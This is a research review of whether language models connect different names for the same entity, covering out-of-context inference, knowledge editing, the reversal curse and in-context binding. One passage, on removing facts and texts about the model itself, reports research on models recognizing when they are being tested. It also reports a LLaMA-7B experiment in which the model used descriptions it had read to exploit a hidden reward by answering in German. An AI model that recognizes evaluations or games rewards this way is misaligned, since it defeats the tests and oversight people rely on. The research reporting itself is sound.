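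This is what premise 4 predicts, but the evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers changed the order of training rather than the similarity alone, and the order could affect transfer in other ways. In the Llama model, the condition with the most transfer didn't have the highest cosine similarity. In the larger Qwen3 8B, ordinary cosine similarity separated the conditions less clearly, so the researchers used a measure based only on the strongest 20% of MLP activations, which gave the expected pattern.

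The order effect also can't apply to every way of connecting names. Pythia learned about the famous people long before it saw their aliases defined, and it could still use what it knew. Learning that two things share a property may be different from learning that one name stands for another.

More importantly, the test counts it as a success when a fact about a chair transfers to a sofa, a different thing, because the two share a property. A fact about Guetta might transfer to Solveig in much the same way. So the best evidence that transfer is associated with similarity doesn't show that it is associated with identity.

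#### Correct inferences and hallucinations

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies when such inferences go wrong. Suppose a model learns that several people live in Paris and speak French, and then that Raul lives in Paris. It reasonably infers that Raul speaks French. But if the others live in Paris and write code in Java, it may also infer that Raul does too.

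The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on invented people. Each model learned two facts about a fifth of the people and only the first fact about the rest. For the people with only one known fact, the researchers ranked ten possible answers for the second fact by the model's probabilities, with 0 as the top rank. The expected answer's average rank was between 0 and 0.13 for real pairs of cities and languages, and between 0.15 and 4.55 for arbitrary pairings, such as a sport with a kind of music.

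Guessing among all ten answers would give an average rank of 4.5, and guessing among the five of the right kind would give 2. Qwen-2-7B's 4.55 for cities with mismatched languages is no better than chance. But most of the other values are below 2, some far below, so the models learned many arbitrary associations from only about four examples of each.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Each person is represented by a row of two numbers, where a 1 in the first place means they live in Paris and a 1 in the second means they use Java. If the model knows both facts about someone, their row is (1, 1). Raul's row is (1, ?). Huang and colleagues show that training can favor solutions with a small *nuclear norm*, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and tends to be low when its rows resemble each other. The nuclear norm is 2 if the missing number is 1 and about 2.24 if it is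 0, so training that favors the smaller norm fills in the 1.

This preference comes from the model's use of two matrices multiplied together. In a simplified transformer, two such matrices produced the inference, but a single matrix in their place did not. With a single matrix, training favors a small sum of squared entries, which is 4 if the missing number is 1 and 3 if it is 0.

This explanation needs no shared entity representation. Raul is a different person from those in Paris, and the model only has to associate one property with another, without treating him as one of them. The same process could make a model seem to have connected two names. If it learns that Velmora Tash is a French club DJ, it might answer that Tash was born in Paris because it associates French club DJs with Paris. Asking about Solveig as well would help reveal this, as would asking about a fact that few other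 French DJs share with Guetta.

### Removing facts, and texts about the model itself

If models can combine separate documents, removing the document that states a dangerous fact may not be enough to keep a model from learning it, because hints can remain scattered across other training documents. This concern motivated the work of Treutlein and colleagues. They conclude that such inference could make it harder to monitor and control what models know, although it was unreliable in the models they tested.

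Krasheninnikov and colleagues think their results may be a reason to remove more kinds of information, including material that would help malicious users and descriptions of how developers evaluate and monitor models. A model could use those descriptions to recognize when it is being tested.

Berglund and colleagues studied fictitious chatbots because of this second risk. A model may learn from research papers how a safety test works, then be given that test in a prompt that doesn't name it. To use what it learned, the model has to connect the prompt with the papers and recognize that the papers apply to itself. Berglund and colleagues compare this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading an article that says the actor Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He understands the article, but he won't look for the medication until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt.

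In 2023, they judged that models at the level of GPT-3 had at best a weak form of this self-knowledge. But one of their experiments showed how a model could exploit a description it had read. They rewarded LLaMA-7B for writing positive film reviews, and gave it a much larger reward for answering in German, which the prompt didn't mention. A model trained on the descriptions of Pangolin soon answered in German 88% of the time, while one trained without them never discovered the larger reward.

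## When does something learned under one name fail to reach another?

A model may learn a fact under one name and fail to recall it under another because it hasn't connected the two names, because researchers taught it the fact by a crude method, or because the question reverses the order of the training text. In *knowledge editing*, researchers change a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer about one chosen fact. Edits made under one name usually reach aliases the model already handles well, but miss many others. The reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A", is a more complete failure, but it is weaker evidence that the model represents two names separately.

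### A new sibling for Prince

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark built from facts in Wikidata. One edit is meant to make a model answer, falsely, that Nicholas Carminowe is a sibling of the musician Prince. In the *subject-alias test*, the researchers then ask the edited model for the sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson". In general, an edit changes the object of a fact (e, r, o) from o to o*, and the test checks whether the model also answers o* for each alias e′ of the subject e.

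A false fact is useful here because it appears in no training text under any name, so the model can't have learned it separately for each alias, the way it could have learned Guetta's birthplace. The edit is therefore close to the experiment proposed for premise 4, in which a model learns that Jack Back keeps bees and then answers questions about David Guetta. About half of the edits in RippleEdits are false facts, and the rest are true facts too recent for the models to have learned.

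Cohen and colleagues compared three methods that change a model's behavior through its parameters:

- ROME changes the weights of one MLP layer.
- MEMIT spreads similar changes over several layers.
- MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary training step into a more targeted one.

They also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the parameters. The models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, LLaMA 7B and GPT-3, all from 2023 or earlier.

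Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% for every reported combination of model, method and group of facts. GPT-3, which was tested only with the new fact in the prompt, scored 100% in all three groups. Models did much worse on other consequences of an edit. For instance, after an edit that gives Prince a new sibling, a model asked for the profession of Prince's sibling should give the new sibling's profession. On questions of this kind, GPT-2 XL scored 17% with MEND, 35% with MEMIT and 38% with ROME.

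But the alias scores exclude many hard cases. Cohen and colleagues counted an edit only if it had worked under the original name. They also kept a test question only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit, so if a model didn't know who Prince Roger Nelson's siblings were, they dropped that question. The test therefore mostly covers aliases under which the model could already recall the old fact. Across all their tests, between 29% and 71% of the questions passed this second filter for GPT-2 XL, depending on the group of facts, and between 55% and 94% for GPT-3.

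### Alias scores in later tests

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, used 120 of the RippleEdits edits about popular entities and describe no such filter for their alias scores. The table shows how often each method produced the new answer:

| | GPT2-XL, edited name | GPT2-XL, alias | LLaMA2-7B, edited name | LLaMA2-7B, alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96% | 53% | 99% | 73% |
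| MEMIT | 55% | 22% | 98% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 30% | 25% | 48% | 24% |
| IKE (new fact in the prompt) | 96% | 1% | 93% | 5% |
| SAKE (steering) | 45% | 70% | 47% | 63% |
| MEGA (steering) | 80% | 64% | 82% | 64% |

ROME's 53% on GPT2-XL is far below the 86.8% minimum in the earlier study, although both studies used the same model and method and took their edits from the same benchmark. The filter could explain much of this difference. If so, edits mainly fail to reach aliases under which the model didn't know the old fact. But the studies also chose different edits and may have scored answers differently. Splitting one set of aliases by whether the model knew the old fact under them would test the explanation directly.

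The results for LLaMA2-7B fit premise 4 better. ROME edited layer 5 of this model and MEMIT edited layers 4 to 8, close to the layers where Sakata and colleagues found that different names of an entity group together best. Most of these edits reached the aliases. A smaller share did in GPT2-XL, and Sakata and colleagues found weaker grouping in a GPT-2 model. Premise 4 predicts this pattern, but the models differ in many other ways that might also explain it.

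IKE's scores of 1% and 5% are surprising because Cohen and colleagues' simpler prompt worked so well. IKE adds 16 worked examples before the new fact. Perhaps these examples led the models to use the new fact only when a question closely matched it. The new fact was in the prompt, so the failure isn't evidence about where the parameters store facts about Prince.

SAKE produced the new answer more often under an alias than under the name it was supposed to edit, so the alias result can't measure how much of a successful edit carries over. SAKE and MEGA (Cao and colleagues' own method) change the model's internal vectors while it answers. A separate detector compares each prompt with examples of the edit to determine whether to make the change. An edit can therefore fail under an alias because the detector doesn't match the prompt to those examples, however the model represents the name.

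### Separate storage or a crude edit?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniEdit*, extended the alias test to a benchmark of 311,142 edits in 25 fields. In one example, they teach a model that geotechnical engineering is a branch of construction engineering, then test it with a question that uses the name "geotechnics". They plot the alias scores but don't list the values. Most editing methods did worse when a question combined an alias with other changes, such as an extra step of reasoning.

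Their overall scores for related questions, which mix aliases with paraphrases, reversals and questions of several steps, depend heavily on the editing method. With a method called GRACE, GPT2-XL was right on 99.7% of the edited questions but only 28.0% of the related ones, the same as before editing. The unedited model could get some right because an answer counts if each of its tokens is among the model's five most probable. GRACE stores edits in a dictionary and applies one only when the model's internal vector is close enough to the stored one. It could therefore fail to apply an edit when a question says "geotechnics", even if later layers treated the two names as the same field.

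A method called SERAC scored 78.8% on the related questions, but it stores the edits in a separate memory and uses another, much smaller model to answer questions that seem relevant to them. Its success therefore isn't evidence that GPT2-XL has a shared representation.

ROME is more informative because it changes a layer that the model uses for every name. It adds a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ, to the layer's weights. If the layer's input is k at "Prince" and k′ at the end of "Prince Roger Nelson", the layer's output changes by

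u(v·k) for "Prince", and u(v·k′) for the alias

The share of the edit that reaches the alias is (v·k′)/(v·k). If v·k is 10 and v·k′ is 8, the alias gets 80% of the change, which may not be enough to alter the answer. This is the one-layer calculation that motivated premise 4, except that the editing method chooses v.

The choice of v makes failures hard to interpret. ROME is designed to change one fact while disturbing others as little as possible, so v may capture whatever distinguishes "Prince" from other names, including its spelling. The edit could then miss an alias whose vector is otherwise very similar. The names could also become more similar in a later layer, after the edit has taken effect. A failed edit therefore shows only that the two inputs differ in one direction at one layer.

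Successes are also ambiguous, because an edit that makes Carminowe the sibling of every musician would pass the alias test. RippleEdits doesn't check for this, because Cohen and colleagues left testing an edit's effects on other subjects to older benchmarks. Researchers could ask the model for the siblings of a similar musician, who would serve as a control as Martin Solveig does for Guetta. They could then compare v·k for that musician with v·k′ for the alias.

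### Facts that don't spread under the same name

Language models often fail to use a newly learned fact in other sentences, even when the name stays the same. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* They taught models one-sentence definitions of things too recent to be in their training data, then tested them on other sentences about those things. One definition described the Mangum Fire as a wildfire in a national forest in Arizona. In the test sentence, the fire was moving "towards Mangum Springs", and the model had to predict "Arizona".

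The researchers measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives the right words a higher probability. The table shows the results for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

| | Before | After fine-tuning on the definition | With the definition in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer appears in the definition | 21.1 | 12.1 | 3.2 |
| Full set, where it usually doesn't | 38.8 | 36.8 | 22.5 |

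Fine-tuning helped a good deal when the model could repeat words from the definition, but very little otherwise. The definitions contained useful information in both cases, since putting them in the prompt sharply lowered perplexity. Putting the definition of something else in the prompt raised perplexity to 55.1 on the full set.

In an easier multiple-choice test, the model had to infer, for example, that a horror series called *Dracula* makes people feel scared. Fine-tuning raised GPT-Neo's accuracy from 34% to 58%, close to the 60% it reached with the definition in the prompt. But accuracy on questions about other entities fell from 34% to 18%, so the training changed much more than the model's knowledge of one series.

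These failures can't come from storing names separately, because the definition and the test sentence used the same name. An alias experiment therefore needs a control that compares the two names on questions of the same difficulty. If a model has learned that Jack Back keeps bees but can't infer that Jack Back probably owns a hive, its failure to infer this about David Guetta isn't evidence about how it relates the two names.

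### The reversal curse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who also ran the Pangolin experiments, described a failure that involves no change of name. A model fine-tuned on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" could complete them when given the name, but couldn't produce the name when given the description. They called this the reversal curse. It resembles the result of the Cleopatra experiment, where a definition stopped helping the model identify a random string if the string came after the name.

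*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) used the original data and found that ordinary fine-tuning still failed completely, even when the model had many attempts at each question. A model trained to reason before answering had some success, and one with the facts in its prompt did best. Reasoning might help because a model can think of possible names and check each one in the direction it learned the fact.

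Edits have the same difficulty. After an edit that makes Carminowe a sibling of Prince, the model should also name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe. Cohen and colleagues include this kind of reversal among the logical consequences of an edit. With ROME, GPT-J got only 5.5% of these consequences right for popular entities, although its alias accuracy was at least 86.8%. The 5.5% also covers other kinds of inference, such as working out a person's mother from a new sibling. Still, an edit can evidently carry over to another name for the subject far more easily than to facts that start from a different entity.

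### An entity as subject and as answer

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that a model represents the same entity differently as a subject and as an answer. When the model reads "Tom Smith's wife is", its lower layers form a representation of Tom Smith from his name. When it has to answer "Tom Smith", its upper layers form a representation that it can use to write the name. Wang and Sun argue that training doesn't adequately connect the two, so facts learned with Tom as the subject remain separate from facts learned with Tom as the answer.

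They first removed names altogether. Each entity and relation in an artificial world had its own single vector, which the model learned during training. The model saw some facts in both directions, so it could learn that six pairs of relations were inverses. For a separate group of entities, it saw each fact in only one direction and was tested on the reverse. Ordinary transformers with 1 to 18 layers achieved a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first.

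Wang and Sun then gave every entity a two-token name, like a first name and a last name, and trained models to predict those tokens. Models of every depth scored 0.0% on reversed questions. The architecture could evidently learn reversal, so something about reading and writing names was preventing it.

To test whether inconsistent representations were responsible, they used a design based on the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts internal representations instead of words. It has two parts:

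1. A recognition module reads a name and computes one vector for the entity.
2. A semantic module takes the subject's vector and the relation, and predicts the vector that the recognition module would compute for the answer.

Training pushes the model's prediction closer to the right entity's vector than to those of other entities in the same batch. The model then uses the same vector for Tom Smith when he is the answer as when it reads his name. With one layer in each module, this design scored 0.864 on reversed questions, although training included no reversed versions of the test facts. This is good evidence that the reversal curse occurs partly because models lack a common representation of an entity across the two roles.

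The score dropped as the model got deeper:

| Semantic layers for each recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

Wang and Sun attribute the drop to a second problem, which they call entanglement. Depth alone doesn't explain it, because an 18-layer model scored 0.944 when entities had their own vectors and the training set was the same size.

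#### When similar names interfere

Suppose a layer computes vectors a and b for two people from hidden activations α and β. Training on both would ideally move each vector in the direction that reduces the error for that person. If g_a and g_b are the gradients of the error for a and b, and η is the step size, a training step actually changes a by

Δa = −η|α|² g_a − η(α·β) g_b

The last term comes from the other person and is large when the two names activate the same units, as "Tom Smith" and "Tom Jones" might. Learning about one Tom then shifts the representation of the other in an irrelevant direction. Wang and Sun argue that these errors accumulate over layers.

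Their experiments fit this account. In the main tests, ten entities shared each first or last token. Increasing this number made reversal much worse, and deeper models scored close to zero at 20. Making the model wider helped only slightly. Replacing the last layer of the recognition module with a *memory layer*, which in effect gives each name its own vector, helped much more. But a standard transformer with a memory layer still failed, so separating names isn't enough if the model represents subjects and answers inconsistently.

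For aliases, the overlap α·β is helpful, because it would let new information about "Jack Back" reach "David Guetta". But overlap partly depends on spelling, so two unrelated people called Tom may share more of it than Guetta's two names do. A model can therefore mix up facts about different people and still fail to combine facts about the same person.

The memory layer stops the mixing by removing the overlap, which also stops any transfer through that overlap. Wang and Sun acknowledge that this design relies on each name referring to a different entity and "would impede learning in cases where synonymy exists". To handle both problems, a model would need to separate similar names of different people and join different names of the same person. Wang and Sun's design can't learn which names to join, and it requires the researchers to specify where in the model each entity's vector is.

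The design did let the model combine separate training facts. It could learn that Z equals 8 from "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.718. Standard transformers failed at this. Each variable had the same name in every fact, so this is evidence about joining texts through a shared name, not an alias.

### Reversal without a single stored fact

Training a model to predict hidden words can also overcome the reversal curse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined whether models trained this way store a fact once, in a form that works in both directions. They used masked language modeling, in which a model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, and a similar method for models that generate text from left to right. In the second method, they gave the model a sentence with some words hidden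 and trained it to predict the full sentence that followed.

In the sentence "A is better than B", A is what the researchers call the source. The reversed question gives B and asks for A. Ordinary next-word training scored close to zero on such questions. The table shows how often the other models answered them correctly:

| | Masked language modeling | Generator with a masked copy | Source never hidden |
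|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

When the researchers stopped hiding the source, so that the model never had to predict it, the model failed completely at reversal. The successful models had therefore practiced something very close to answering the reversed question.

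For 20 facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared a model's internal vector just before it answered the forward question with its vector just before it answered the reversed one. The two were far apart. Using a linear probe, they also found no distinctive step from a fact to its reverse. The difference between the two vectors looked like the difference between unrelated facts in the generator, and like the difference between facts with the same source in the masked model. They conclude that both kinds of model probably store the two directions as separate entries, though they don't rule out a nonlinear connection.

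This is evidence against a single stored fact, but much weaker evidence against a shared representation of an entity. The researchers recorded the vectors just before the answer, where one vector has to produce B and the other A, so the two would have to differ even if the model represented A identically throughout. A better comparison for aliases would use the vectors at A's own names, before the model prepares different answers.

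#### A trivial sentence that helps

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, taught models to answer reversed questions through ordinary next-word training, without adding the reversed facts. They instead added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These are identity bridges, which also helped models connect facts in two steps. A model with 1 billion parameters then answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none.

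A small calculation shows why such a statement could help. Suppose a model learns that Alice's husband is Bob. Each row below is the name the model reads, and each column is a name it might write. Ignoring the words "husband" and "wife", training fixes three of the four numbers:

| | Writes "Alice" | Writes "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Reads "Alice" | 1 | 1 |
| Reads "Bob" | ? | 1 |

This is the same problem as guessing whether Raul uses Java, and training that favors a small nuclear norm again sets the missing entry to 1. Without the two identity statements, the only fixed entry is the one for reading "Alice" and writing "Bob", and the matrix with the smallest norm has 0 everywhere else.

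Ma and colleagues prove a fuller version for a one-layer transformer, assuming that opposite relations such as "husband" and "wife" have opposite vectors. In their proof, they also recast the reversal problem as the kind of out-of-context reasoning seen in Raul's case.

The result suggests that much of the reversal curse is a missing connection between reading a name and writing it. It also narrows what Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiment shows. A model may need practice in writing the source's name, but not always in answer to the reversed question. Some identity statements come closer than others to answering that question, however. Another of Ma and colleagues' examples, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", states the reversed relation without naming Bob.

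### Which failures count against a shared representation?

The strongest evidence against complete sharing comes from editing LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT. The edits nearly always worked under the edited name, but about a quarter of the alias questions failed with ROME and a fifth with MEMIT, even though they asked for the same fact in the same direction. If both names had led to identical vectors at the edited layers, a successful edit should not have failed just because the question used an alias. But if the failures are mostly for aliases the model barely knows, they show that it never connected those names, not that it lacks a shared representation of the names it does know.

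GRACE's failures on related questions depend on a rule outside the model, and the failures that Onoe and colleagues found occurred under a single name. Both come from the method used to add a fact, so they aren't evidence that the model represents an entity's names differently.

The reversal curse is harder to classify. If a model used one representation for "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" in both reading and writing, we would expect it to name her from the description. Its failure to do so is evidence against the complete merger that mental-file theorists describe. The model might still form the same representation when it reads either expression, but be unable to produce her name from it.

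Questions about aliases often don't require that step. To give Jack Back's birthplace, a model has to write "Paris", but not "David Guetta". The reversal curse prevents this only if the model needs to retrieve Guetta's name first and has learned the link from "David Guetta" to "Jack Back" but not the reverse.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by teaching a model two facts in separate documents, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a film and that Daphne Barrington was born in Oslo. They would then ask who directed the film and where its director was born. If the model answers "Oslo" but can't name her, it must be able to use the description to retrieve facts about her, just not her name. If it fails both questions but answers similarly difficult ones that use her name, it probably hasn't connected the description with her at all. The film should have an invented title,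 and other invented directors should have different birthplaces, so that the model can't succeed by guessing.

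## Does a model connect texts that use different names when it reads them together?

A model can connect them, but it missed many of the links in the closest available test. If a user pastes in the biography of David Guetta and then the chart report on Jack Back, attention can bring information from "Guetta" directly to "Back", so the model can make the link without having stored anything about either name. The link is gone when the conversation ends. The researchers in the Cleopatra experiment ruled out this route by keeping their training texts separate.

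### How a model ties facts to names in a prompt

Suppose a prompt says that Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. A model asked where Bob lives should answer "Bangkok". It can't have learned this pairing in training, so, as Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, point out, its internal vectors must carry the pairing. They proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with a *binding ID*, by adding a vector to each:

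name: f(e) + b(k)

country: g(a) + c(k)

Here f(e) represents the name, g(a) represents the country, and b(k) and c(k) mark them as pair k. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country marked as part of Bob's pair.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA 30B by swapping the marks on the two countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as we would expect if the model now matched Alice with Thailand. When they also swapped the marks on the names, the original pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding random vectors instead had almost no effect.

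Binding IDs keep pairs apart, so they can't by themselves join two names. In the Guetta example, one ID would tie "David Guetta" to Paris and another "Jack Back" to "(It Happens) Sometimes". To say where the musician behind the single was born, the model has to get from the song to Jack Back, then to David Guetta, and then to Paris. The IDs help only with the first and last steps.

#### Ann loves ale

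Later work found that models use more than one method to retrieve such pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by "What does Tim love?" They then patched in the vector from the end of a different prompt, in which Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about Ann. The new answer depended on what information the vector carried:

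| Mechanism | What the patched vector points to | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | pie |

All three mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The positional one worked well at the beginning and end of a list, but in the middle of a list of 20 it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. There the model relied more on the other two, and which of them mattered more depended on word order. Attention only reaches earlier words, so the model can store information about Ann at "ale" but not information about ale at "Ann". The lexical mechanism therefore works for "What does Ann love?", while "Who loves ale?" needs the reflexive one.

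Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of the candidate answer in pair i:

Yᵢ = w_P · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_L · [i = i_L] + w_R · [i = i_R]

The three mechanisms point to pairs i_P, i_L and i_R. N is a bell curve centered on i_P, each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights w are fitted to the model's behavior. For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions based on position alone scored 0.44.

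### What if the question uses another name?

Neither paper tested this, but their results suggest where a change of name would cause trouble. For example, the list might contain "Jack Back loves jam" and the question might be "What does David Guetta love?"

The lexical mechanism would have to match "Guetta" in the question with information about "Back" that the model attached to "jam". Gemma 2 2B could compute the signal for this match from the name in the question alone. Its accuracy was still 90% when the researchers stopped that name from attending to any name or object in the list. With an alias, the model would therefore need to compute a similar enough signal from a different string, so similar representations of the two names could directly affect the answer. But the relevant information was in layers 12 to 19 of Gemma, well past the early layers where Sakata and colleagues found that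 names of one entity group best in other models.

The reflexive mechanism depends more on attention. If the answer comes before the name, as in "Jam delights Jack Back. What delights David Guetta?", the model must attend from "Guetta" to "Back" to retrieve the pointer to "jam". When the question repeated the name from the text, blocking this step cut accuracy to 6%. An alias might have the same effect if attention failed to connect the two names. The positional mechanism also needs a match to identify which pair the question is about.

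The closest evidence is a test in which Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched in information about a name that wasn't in the list, such as Max. The lexical mechanism then had no matching name to use, and the answers scattered around the position that the positional mechanism indicated. This corresponds to dropping the lexical term from the formula and leaving the bell curve. But Max is a different person from everyone in the list, so a model should find no match. A better test would patch in information from a question about "Jack Back" when the list contains "David Guetta", with "Martin Solveig" as the control.

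Some evidence suggests that a model can retrieve more than the exact string from an earlier mention. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B prompts such as "My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name?" They then stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, except at the position that produces the answer. Almost half the time, the model gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". He and colleagues conclude that copying a name and retrieving the entity behind it are different computations. However, "George" and "Orwell" often occur side by side as parts of one familiar name, so an answer such as "Eric Blair", Orwell's real name, would have been more convincing.

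### Different people with the same name

Models can also make the opposite mistake and connect texts about different people who share a name. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tested for this with 7,220 questions, of which GPT-4 was given 500. The questions were based on Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the different things a name can refer to. For each question, the model received short passages about several things that share a name and had to give every answer along with the full name it belonged to.

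One question is when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama 2 7B treated the two men as one, answering that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

GPT-4 gave a complete answer to about 38% of the questions, and to 58% when the prompt included two solved examples. Mistral 7B did so for about 33% and 43%. Much of the difficulty came from having several passages. On a score that requires both the right answer and the right full name, the five models scored 0.23 to 0.47 with several passages and 0.70 to 0.80 with only one.

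These figures overstate how often the models confused people. An answer about Felix alone is incomplete but correct, and a question about "Senator Grundy" suggests there is only one. GPT-4's gain of 20 points from two examples suggests that it could often tell the people apart but needed to be shown that it should list them all. This would fit Sakata and colleagues' finding that models represent the two Georgias differently. The models are from 2023, so current ones probably do much better.

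### Cross-document coreference benchmarks

Researchers have long tested whether programs can tell which expressions in different documents refer to the same thing. In *SEAM*, Lior, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) adapted two datasets of this kind for language models. They gave the model a set of documents in one prompt, numbered the relevant expressions, and asked it to sort the numbers into groups. Prompts averaged about 23 news articles for one dataset, ECB+, and about 48 scientific texts for the other, SciCo. In SciCo, a model has to group "autonomous vehicle" with "self driving cars", but separate the "transformers" of machine learning from those of electrical engineering.

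SEAM's tasks were difficult for the seven open-weight models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Input length didn't correlate with success on any of the datasets, so long prompts alone don't explain the difficulty.

Systems built for this task do well on ECB+. One from *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (2025) scored 88.4 out of 100 on events, averaged over three measures of how well the groups match the correct ones. But a high score on ECB+ is weak evidence that a system can match different names for the same thing. In *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets*, Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2026) grouped expressions by their main word alone. This method scored 60.9 on ECB+ and averaged 57.0 over 12 datasets. It scored only 42.4 on a dataset that pairs news articles with scientific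 papers, where journalists and scientists often use different words for the same thing.

Even when a text refers to the same thing in different words, those words are usually descriptions, such as "a new economic policy" and "this initiative", rather than two proper names. *CADEL* (2026) reports that in its collection of Japanese administrative web documents, the expressions for one thing rarely include several different proper names. A model could therefore fail on every pair of aliases like "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" and still score well on such data.

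### When a memory system reads a new name

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested changed names more directly. Many AI agents have a memory system that stores statements. If the memory contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and then receives "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", the system should replace the old statement. To do so, it has to detect that both are about Sagan's current team.

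Murshed's test set had 468 facts from Wikidata that changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. In one condition, every statement used the full name. In the other, the first statement used the full name and later ones used a short form, such as "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. Murshed gave the language model GLM-4.6 each new statement along with the four most similar statements in memory, and the model had to identify which of the four, if any, described the same fact.

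The table compares GLM-4.6 with other ways of recognizing a fact. It gives the share of questions for which the memory's top result was up to date:

| Method | Full names | Short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a list of full names | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similarity of sentence vectors | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Name matcher with a table of aliases | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Perfect recognition | 97.9% | 82.7% |

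Even perfect recognition loses 15 points with short forms, because the questions always use full names, which makes the right statement harder to retrieve from memory. GLM-4.6 loses 39 points. It stored 52.4% of the facts as two or more separate facts, up from 27.6% with full names. The right statement was among the four it was given 86% of the time, so in most cases it had both names in its input and didn't connect them. It rarely made the opposite mistake of merging different facts.

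Some of this caution is reasonable, because a short form such as "Marcelo" could refer to many people and the model saw only single sentences, without dates or a list of names. The 27.6% also shows that the model often kept statements apart even when the name was the same, perhaps because it treated playing for two teams as two separate facts. Murshed tried only one model and one prompt here, and notes that other prompts or a model trained for the task would plausibly do better.

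Short forms are also easier than real aliases in one respect, because they repeat part of the full name. Murshed ran a further test with 1,176 forms that people actually use, including "VR46" for the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi. A name matcher with a complete table of aliases came within a point of perfect recognition, while one that compared spelling was about 9 points short. The test didn't include GLM-4.6, whose result would have been informative because a model can connect "VR46" with Rossi only through something it learned in training or a clue in the statements.

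Different names can also keep two texts from appearing in the same prompt. In a system called ERASE, a language model reviews the five stored statements most similar to each new one and corrects any that are out of date. With GLM-4.6, the top result was up to date for 95.3% of 150 facts with full names, but 71.3% with short forms. Murshed found that when the new statement used a short form, the search often failed to retrieve the old one, so the model could not connect them.

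### Did the model already have the link?

When a model connects two names in a prompt, it may have learned the link in training or worked it out from the texts. Researchers could separate these by varying the names and the clues. Suppose the biography and the chart report share no clue that identifies Guetta, and the model still gives Paris as the birthplace of the musician behind the single. If it can't do this for invented musicians, it probably learned in training that Jack Back is Guetta. If it connects an invented musician's two names only when both texts mention the same invented album, it must be making the link from the prompt. That result wouldn't show whether the model would have connected the two texts if they had appeared separately in its training data.
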